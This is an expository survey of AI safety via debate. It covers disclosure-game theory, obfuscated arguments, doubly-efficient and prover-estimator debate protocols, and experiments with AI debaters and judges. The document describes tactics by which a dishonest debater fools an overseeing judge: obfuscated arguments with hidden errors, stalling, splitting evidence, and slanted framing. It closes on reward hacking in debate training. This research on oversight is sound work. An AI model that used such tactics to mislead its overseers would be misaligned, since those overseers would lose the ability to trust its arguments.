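In some feature debates, the judge keeps changing its mind. Suppose each step of a ten-step calculation has a 1 percent chance of containing a sign error, and the calculation is correct if the number of errors is even, because they cancel out. The judge begins 91 percent confident that the calculation is correct. After seeing one error, it is 92 percent confident that the calculation is wrong, and after seeing a second, it is 93 percent confident that it is correct. If there are many errors to reveal, the debater who speaks last wins.

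One can detect such debates by running them twice, reversing the order of speakers the second time. If two perfect debaters would leave the judge at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, some answer that a debater could safely give must be wrong by at least 0.2.

A debater can also stall by making the other side use its turns to answer objections. Suppose a log contains an alarming entry and a later one showing that the first was harmless, both so unusual that the judge had not considered them. When the opponent shows the alarming entry, the judge's confidence in the patch falls sharply, and the supporter has to use a turn to show the later one. If the explanation takes three entries, the supporter has to use three turns to answer one objection.

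Some questions are easier because most features hardly affect the answer. In one version of the model, each argument reveals a single binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. With 25 arguments per side, the error is at most about 3 percent of the maximum difference the features could make.

Debate is also more stable when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. The judge multiplies the odds by the strength of each fact, so each side shows its strongest facts and the order of speech makes no difference. But the judge can still be badly wrong. Suppose 32 facts favour the patch and 8 count against it, each fact doubles the odds for its side, and each advocate can show four. The eight facts shown cancel out, and the judge's probability that the patch is good stays at 1/2. The full evidence would give odds of about 17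 million to one in favour of the patch, and reversing the order of speech would not reveal the error.

### Measuring how much choice each side has

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) show in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* how a judge can do much better in this situation. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually come before rises or falls in productivity. The minimum wage has risen 40 times across 200 historical periods. Productivity either rose after 32 of those increases and fell after 8, or fell after 32 and rose after 8, and the politician considers both equally likely. Two economists with opposite aims know all the cases, and the politician has time to verify four examples from each.

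Both economists can always produce four examples, so the politician learns nothing when they do. The politician could learn more by announcing a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. Because the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit.

The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets of four, while the other can choose from only 70. Heckett and Conitzer use this difference in two ways, depending on whether each economist knows which examples the other has.

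If they do not know, the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four for each economist. Each economist submits its highest-ranked available set, and the higher-ranked submission wins. Each of the 36,030 available sets is equally likely to rank highest, and 70 of them belong to the wrong economist, who therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2 percent. This is an average over all random rankings, so at least one ranking does as well or better.

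Ranking sets instead of single examples makes the method much more accurate. The error would be 8/40, or 20 percent, if each economist submitted one example, about 5 percent with two, and about 1 percent with three. The politician would also want to follow the ranking even without having promised to, because a higher-ranked set is more likely to come from the economist with more sets to choose from.

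If the economists know each other's examples, the politician can get the error below 0.0035 percent, or one in 28,000.

1. For each economist separately, the politician highlights every possible set of four with a probability of about 0.45 percent.
2. For every pair of highlighted sets, one from each economist, a coin toss decides in advance which would win.
3. The politician publishes the results. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted, and if neither economist submits a highlighted set, a coin toss decides.

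The economist with more examples has about 162 highlighted sets on average, while the other averages 0.3 and usually has none. Even if the second economist had three, each of the first economist's sets would have a one in eight chance of beating all three, so the chance that none of the 162 would do so is less than one in a billion. The first economist therefore almost always has a set that is certain to win, but must know what the opponent might submit to find it.

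In general, if the side that should win has m possible submissions and the other side has n, the random ranking has an error of n/(m + n). When m is much larger than n, doubling the ratio m/n roughly halves the error. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when the sides do not know each other's submissions, no method can improve on this rate for all debates, because in some of them every rule has an error of at least n/(2m). When the sides do know, highlighting makes the error fall faster than any power of the ratio. Even then, if m is only 1.5 times n, every rule has an error of at least 1/6 in some debates.

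Knowing which argument the other side holds can matter more than having extra arguments. Suppose there are three arguments that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors. If the side in the wrong always has one of them and the side in the right has only the one that beats it, the judge never makes a mistake. If the side in the right has all three but cannot see which one its opponent holds, every judging rule has an error of at least 1/6.

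### Why a perfect rule is hard to find

These methods leave a small error. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The problem is in NP because a proposed rule is easy to check, one possible situation at a time.

To show that this problem is as hard as the rest, Heckett and Conitzer turn a well-known logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true or y is false".

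The debate has one situation for each variable and one for each condition. In the situation for x, the first debater should win and can say either "x is true" or "x is false". A perfect rule must make one of these statements unbeatable, which amounts to choosing a value for x. In the situation for a condition, the second debater should win and can name one variable in that condition. The first debater can state only values that fail to meet the condition. The second debater can be sure of winning only by naming a variable whose chosen value meets it. A perfect rule therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

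Finding the best rule is difficult, but when one side has many more arguments than the other, a random ranking gives a low error.

The practical obstacle is the size of the rule. In the minimum wage example, there are about 65 million possible sets for each economist, and Heckett and Conitzer ask how advocates could respond well to a compressed description of the rule. A politician could publish a short program that gives every set a random-looking score, and an economist could run it on 35,960 sets in moments. With 1,000 examples, there would be about 41 billion sets, and the outcome would begin to depend on who could search faster.

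### When one fact outweighs many

Heckett and Conitzer's error bounds are useful only if the correct side usually has more arguments. Suppose instead that the supporter of a patch has 32 weak facts, each of which multiplies the odds that the patch is safe by 1.1. The opponent has seven equally weak facts and one decisive fact, such as a reproducible crash, which is 1,000 times as likely if the patch is unsafe. If the odds start even, the patch has about a 1 percent chance of being safe given all the evidence.

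With a random ranking, the supporter would still win 99.8 percent of the time. Half of the opponent's 70 possible sets include the crash, but the ranking ignores what the sets contain. A judge who weighed the evidence would do much better. If each side showed its four strongest facts, this judge would put the chance that the patch is safe at about 0.1 percent and reject it. The same judge could not tell which side was right when all the facts had equal strength and the sides differed only in how many they had.

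The judge could combine the two approaches by comparing the strength of the submitted facts first and using the ranking only when the facts are about equally strong. This requires the judge to recognise a decisive fact, because a judge who cannot will reward the side with more to say.

The set of available arguments must also be fixed. If the economist with 8 examples could split each into two, it would have 16 examples and 1,820 possible sets, and the error of the random ranking would rise from 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. An AI advocate that can run as many trivial tests as it likes could do the same on a larger scale.

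### Dividing the judge's attention

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* considers an institution that registers every item of evidence in advance, so advocates cannot split items or add new ones. The institution cannot force anyone to disclose, but it decides how much weight each side's evidence will get. Two opposed advocates own separate collections of studies. The face-value judge averages the results it sees, unlike the executive in Gao's model, who also considers the size of the dataset.

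Suppose each side has 100 studies of a policy's effect, of which 20 give a result of 9 and 80 give a result of 4. The correct average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low estimate and shows only 4s. If the institution makes sure the judge sees as many 9s as 4s, the judge will estimate 6.5.

The institution can instead give every study an equal slot, which stays empty if the study's owner withholds it. The first advocate then fills 20 slots with 9s and the second fills 80 with 4s. The average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5, which is correct, although the second advocate appears to speak four times as much as the first.

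More generally, adding a result above the average raises it, and adding one below lowers it. One advocate therefore shows every result above the final average, and the other shows every result below it. The paper proves that only one average is consistent with this behaviour. When the collections are large and drawn from the same distribution, equal attention makes that average correct even if the distribution is lopsided, because deviations above and below a mean always balance.

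If the collections differ, the side whose results deviate further in its favour should get less attention. For example, if both sides' results are spread evenly around the truth but one side's are spread 2.25 times as widely, that side should get 4/13 of the attention, or about 31 percent.

An advocate shows less of its evidence when it gets more attention. Suppose both sides' results are spread evenly from 0 to 10. With equal attention, the estimate is 5 and each side shows half of its studies. If the institution gives the high side 80 percent of the attention, the estimate rises to about 6.7. The high side then shows only a third of its studies, with an average result of 8.3 instead of 7.5, while the low side shows two thirds of its own. How often each side speaks would therefore be a poor measure of which side the institution favours.

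The scheme depends on leaving the slots of withheld studies empty. If each advocate could transfer the weight of its withheld studies to the ones it shows, it would show only its most extreme results. In the example with 9s and 4s, the estimate would return to 6.5. When every state of the world can produce the same range of results, large collections of studies would then always lead to the same estimate, whatever the truth was. Even a small amount of transfer can cause errors that no fixed division of attention corrects.

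The institution may also have to divide attention before it knows which side has the more widely spread evidence. In one example from the paper, the true effect is 6 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise. The high side's results are more spread out when the true effect is 4, and the low side's are more spread out when it is 6. Equal attention leads to an estimate of 5.7 when the true effect is 6 and 4.3 when it is 4. Giving the high side 61 percent of the attention changes these estimates to about 5.87 and 4.48. This lowers the average squared error by about a third because the estimate improves in the more likely case.

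Even the right division of attention does not fully make up for the missing studies. When both collections are spread evenly over the same range, random variation in the estimate is 25 percent greater than with full disclosure. The results also depend on the judge being naive. They hold in weaker form if the judge treats each empty slot as a neutral result with less weight than a real one. But if the judge worked out why each slot was empty, withholding a study would change the judge's belief, and the advocates might no longer divide their evidence at the average.

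## Evidence that is hard to check

When the supporter of a patch shows a test report, the judge can read the results at once. But when the evidence is a proof or a chain of reasoning with thousands of steps, the judge may be able to check any one step without having time to check them all. An opponent who knows that the conclusion is false knows that the argument contains an error, but may be unable to find it.

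### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 when they tested debate with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two people who understood a physics puzzle defended different answers to a judge who did not. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by dodging questions or using a phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement" in two senses. The researchers responded by narrowing each round to a single claim and adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later rounds.

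*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, a tactic that neither remedy stops. A few false steps in such an argument are enough to make its conclusion wrong, and neither debater knows where they are.

Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a patch is safe. She picks a statement that neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can settle and that has an even chance of being true, such as "the March outage began in the network". She asserts that the statement is true, and that if it is true, the patch is safe. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false, and Bob cannot tell which. Alice can split each assertion in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. Bob knows that the argument fails, but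 if he picks an assertion at random, he has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the error.

This defeats Lipman and Seppi's refutation rule, under which the judge believes a claim unless somebody refutes it. Their condition guarantees that evidence against a false claim exists, and the advocates in their model already hold all the evidence. Here the evidence also exists, but Bob would have to search for it and may be unable to find it.

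The judge cannot solve the problem by taking Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The honest debater cites a test showing that the number is not prime and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can say that one of these assertions is false but not which one, because that would require information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute in a reasonable time. But the dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test contains an error that is hard to locate.

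Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain why errors in a short proof are easier to find than prime factors. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long. Two contained around 30 statements each when the researchers had written out less than half of them, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a statement to favour the honest side. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the obfuscated arguments.

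Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. Suppose sound and unsound arguments are equally common, and an unsound one has a single false step among 1,000. If the judge checks 50 steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 to 51 percent. But if at least 250 steps had to be false for the conclusion to fail, ten checks that found no error would raise it to about 95 percent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

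### Adding information and blurring it

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, show how much a judge can lose when advocates can obscure each other's information. Two debaters choose in turn what the judge will learn, and both commit to their plans before anyone knows the truth, as in Bayesian persuasion. In one version, the second debater can only add to what the first reveals. In the other, the second can only blur it, for example by casting doubt on the first debater's credibility. If the debaters' interests are directly opposed, the judge learns everything in the first version and nothing in the second.

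In the patch example, suppose the judge approves a patch if it is at least 60 percent likely to be safe. The supporter gains a point from approval and the opponent loses one. When the second speaker can only add information, either advocate can reveal the whole truth, and the other cannot hide it again. Each can therefore guarantee at least the payoff from full revelation. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that, so the judge approves exactly the safe patches.

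When the second speaker can only blur, either advocate can keep the judge completely ignorant, the first by revealing nothing and the second by blurring everything. The judge then decides from the prior alone, rejecting every patch if half of all patches are safe and approving every patch if 70 percent are. Neither result depends on who speaks first. But if payoffs are proportional to the judge's belief, no plan made in advance changes the advocates' average payoffs, so they have no reason to go to either extreme.

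In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, the second speaker can erase anything without penalty, whereas a judge with a written record can go back to the original evidence. An obfuscated argument leaves that evidence in place but surrounds it with claims that nobody can check. Researchers have since proposed protocols that restrict the arguments a debater can use to do this.

### Writing out every step

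*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only whether that step follows from the earlier ones it uses. An honest Bob can find any error by working through the steps in order. Alice can no longer assert that a number has no factor below X without writing out the calculation that shows it.

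If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater's work grows at most in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater's work and the judge's stay manageable.

Another version handles questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she excludes one because she expects three quarters of raters to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. This works only if small errors in such estimates hardly change the final answer. An average meets this condition, but whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even does not.

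The number of ratings is constant but can be very large. Even if the final answer can shift by no more than the largest error in the estimates, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings to settle one objection. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

A more basic limitation is that somebody must write the argument out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short in a form an AI system can follow may be far too long to produce in a form people can judge. Debaters would then have to break the argument into parts and explore only a few, which brings back the original problem.

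### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, does not require Bob to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is true. Alice earns a small reward that depends on how far Bob agrees with her.
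2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles the subclaims for the moment, and these answers determine whether the main claim would be true. If Alice has correctly said which way Bob's earlier probability was wrong, she gains the size of the discrepancy on average. If she has picked the wrong direction, she loses it. Bob's payoff is the reverse of hers.
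5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she instead picks one subclaim, says that 90 percent is too low and sends it to the human judge, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

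Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can limit her gain from such disputes to almost nothing, using a limited amount of computation beyond hers. But the bound on Bob's computation rises steeply with the number of subclaims, with one factor growing from about 1,500 for three subclaims to 11 billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody could do in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one.

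A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a correct argument. If a claim depends on 100 true subclaims, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice knows that he is wrong, but she gains only 0.01 by disputing any one of them. To win reliably, she needs an argument that depends less on every subclaim being true.

The theorem defines this precisely with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is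 100.

An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and has a stable argument gets a positive payoff on average, whatever Bob does. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that she can recover earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or the human judge. If all her arguments are unstable, she can lose even when she is right. Many mathematical proofs may be unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could have a computer check those parts and use debate for less exact claims.

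The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good reply. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects it by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

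### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, and so on until a human judges the last one.

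If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim when most of the 99 are against it, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has at least a 26 percent chance of finding a misreported paper by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 support it, he might have just a 2 percent chance, so he objects instead that a few errors could overturn her argument. This gives Alice a new burden of proof, because she must present an argument that could fail only if it contained many errors.

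For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights, which is ρ in the stability condition, measures the argument's sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

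Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is at most 4 and there are three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64. Running the debate 293 times would then catch a false claim at least 99 percent of the time, and an honest Alice with suitable arguments would never lose. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging nearly a million final claims.

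Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This guarantee covers each question separately, but it holds only if several requirements are met.

- At every level, Alice must be able to find a way of dividing the claim that is not too sensitive, and must know the answers to the parts.
- The judge must be able to tell whether correct answers to the parts would settle the claim.
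- The judge must answer the final question correctly. The proof treats the human's answer as the truth, so it offers no protection against the human's mistakes.

Outside these conditions, a single debate can reward dishonesty. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. An honest Alice loses immediately. If she exaggerates and says 66 do, Bob picks one of the 16 misreported papers only 24 percent of the time, so she wins about three debates in four. Repeating the debate and rejecting the claim after any loss would catch the exaggeration, but a true claim would still fail.

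Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do fundamentally better. If ρ is at least 4 at every point in a three-level argument and the final questions are all different, Bob and the judge together need at least 63 answers to reach the right verdict 99 percent of the time. Doing better would require either less sensitive arguments or some knowledge of how human answers to different questions are related.

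### Training models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

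The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. The prover was trained after every fifth batch, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. The runs with the smallest model lasted up to 100 batches.

Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its errors fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. The larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it had access to the passage.

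Guan and Hou describe these outcomes as degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements fit the simpler description that the prover learned almost nothing.

The results count against this training setup rather than the theorem, and Guan and Hou also say they have not refuted the theorem. The theorem assumes an estimator that responds well to the prover, and its guarantee for an honest prover assumes stable arguments with parts the prover can answer. The experiment met none of these assumptions. Its estimator also learned to match the larger models' verdicts, while the theorem gives the estimator the opposite of the prover's payoff.

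Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot distinguish a structural failure from one caused by limited scale. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, and its 120 rounds of training took four days. The study shows that good incentives don't help if training never finds the strategies they reward, and the proof provides no practical way to find them. Li and colleagues' protocol would remove one obstacle, because Bob would no longer have to estimate probabilities, but Alice would still have to produce subclaims that are relevant to the main claim.

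The experiment also did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not construct arguments with hidden errors or measure how often such arguments occurred. They recommend first making the final judgments reliable and the subclaims coherent, then training the estimator by itself, and only after that testing the system on deep arguments with hidden errors.

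## What experiments with AI debaters show

Most experiments with AI debaters use a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers over a few rounds, and a person or a weaker model chooses between the answers. These experiments can be viewed as disclosure games that differ in what the judge can check and what the debaters can leave out.

### Debates about a hidden text

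In Irving and colleagues' image game, the debaters could reveal only true pixels, and the classifier drew no conclusions from the pixels they withheld. Reading-comprehension experiments came closer to the economists' model of two informed advocates. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges could trust quotations from the hidden story. A debater could leave out a damaging passage, but its opponent had read the same story and could quote it. In consultancy, there is no opponent to supply the missing passage, so the judge has to suspect that something is missing and ask about it.

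*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the early results. Very short debates about passages hidden from the judges did not help them, but Michael and colleagues' longer debates beat consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on tasks with no hidden text and found little gain over asking the judge directly.

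*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that using a more capable judge did not make up for the judge not seeing a document. In one of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims, with and without seeing the documents. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the documents and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with them. The judges were suspicious of claims they could not check, but this did not make them accurate. They rejected 43 percent of the supported claims without the documents, compared with 15 percent with them.

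In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how debate results change with the ability of the judge and the debaters. Models of varying ability took both roles in three-round debates, and judges did not see the debaters' source texts. The researchers rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, using the Elo scale from chess. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither rating changed much with ability.

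These trends favour the judge, but the judge's success rate starts low. Engels and colleagues estimate that, even with the best number of intermediate models to bridge the gap, a judge overseeing a model 400 points more capable would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Claims on which judges already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with skeptical views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. The judges could ask questions during three rounds. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

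Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. In consultancy, a lone advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so its defense of a claim was no evidence that the claim was true. Judges agreed with the consultant's side half the time before the sessions, but afterwards they agreed with it 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong.

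The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4 to 56.0 percent after consultancy. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. A judge who allowed for the consultant's selection of evidence could still have learned from it, and would not have become less accurate on average. Among skeptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

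Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models classify the methods of persuasion. Both models found that debaters used conflicting evidence on 67 percent of claims, compared with 43 to 56 percent for consultants. This fits the theory that an opponent introduces evidence a lone advocate would omit, although the classification did not record what anyone withheld.

AI judges did about as well as people in these debates. GPT-4o reached 69.8 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 70.7 percent. When GPT-4o imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3 percent, or 78.5 percent if the debaters knew whom it was imitating.

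*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a larger difference between people and models. The study used 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and 507 people took part across its protocols. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The debaters had no source hidden from the judge, and no software verified their evidence. Judges could rely only on what they already knew and on how well the arguments held together.

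Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy group. The debate group started well below chance because the study deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics. Random guessing after the debate would have raised this group's accuracy to about 50 percent, so the debates may account for only part of the improvement.

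The AI judges started with much higher accuracy.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. According to the study, debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and most of these models probably had the facts already. That explains the small gains but not Gemma's large loss. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, in which case they only led it to abandon correct answers.

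Combining several judges helped people more than models. When groups of people voted, with more confident votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. No comparable voting rule significantly helped the AI judges. In the same study, panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate after three or four of them had been given a false belief about the topic and the rest the true one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to a correct answer 8.6 percent of the time. On panels drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Copies of a judge may therefore be as poor a safeguard as copies of an opponent, although the mixed panels also differed in the personalities assigned to the judges.

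### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate without hidden evidence. One model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. Consultancy has no critic, and the proposer defends an answer it chose.

The critic cannot reveal a hidden fact. However, like the opponent in the prime-counting debate, it can direct the judge to a useful check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Unlike an advocate with a fixed aim, the critic can also agree, so when it raises no objection, that can be useful information for the judge.

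The study compared five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. It scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they recognise correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows, for consultancy and then debate, how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks the answer |
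|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. A threshold of judge ability does not explain this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of its puzzles but benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. Even in programming, the two judges that did not benefit were only somewhat less able than the one that did.

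In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was also better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, five pairs are too few to show which mattered more. The first Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

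Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. Once a judge has confirmed that an input breaks a program, it doesn't need the proposer's reply.

Judges can also disregard evidence they have already recognised. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AI judges that gave one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, although their instructions allowed other verdicts. The judges first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict. On most of the claims where they wrongly took one side, they had listed the evidence against their verdict, although two open-weight models did so less than half the time. More disclosure would not have helped a judge that had already listed the evidence it disregarded.

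### The same facts in different words

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) held the facts nearly constant and changed how one side presented them. Each of 369 people judged a written debate about a detective story they had not read, choosing between the culprit and an innocent suspect. The debaters could not invent evidence, but each opened with facts that favoured its own side.

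The researchers rewrote only one side's later speeches, adding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early emphasis on particular facts. Judgments moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the rewritten speeches (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant by itself. The average may overstate the effect of such rewriting in general, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI models toward that side and none away from it.

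The opponents' replies were written for the original debate, so they never challenged the slanted presentation. The format also banned new evidence in the final speeches, so a debater could not correct a mistaken impression at that stage by producing the missing evidence, as an advocate does in the economists' proof.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the two in which the side accusing the culprit spoke first may have been easier.

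People who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Judges might decide better if they asked what each side has proved, although Liu and colleagues did not test whether telling them to do so would help.

### Training debaters to win

Unlike these studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters using the judge's verdicts as the reward. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's answer was correct and did not change during training. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

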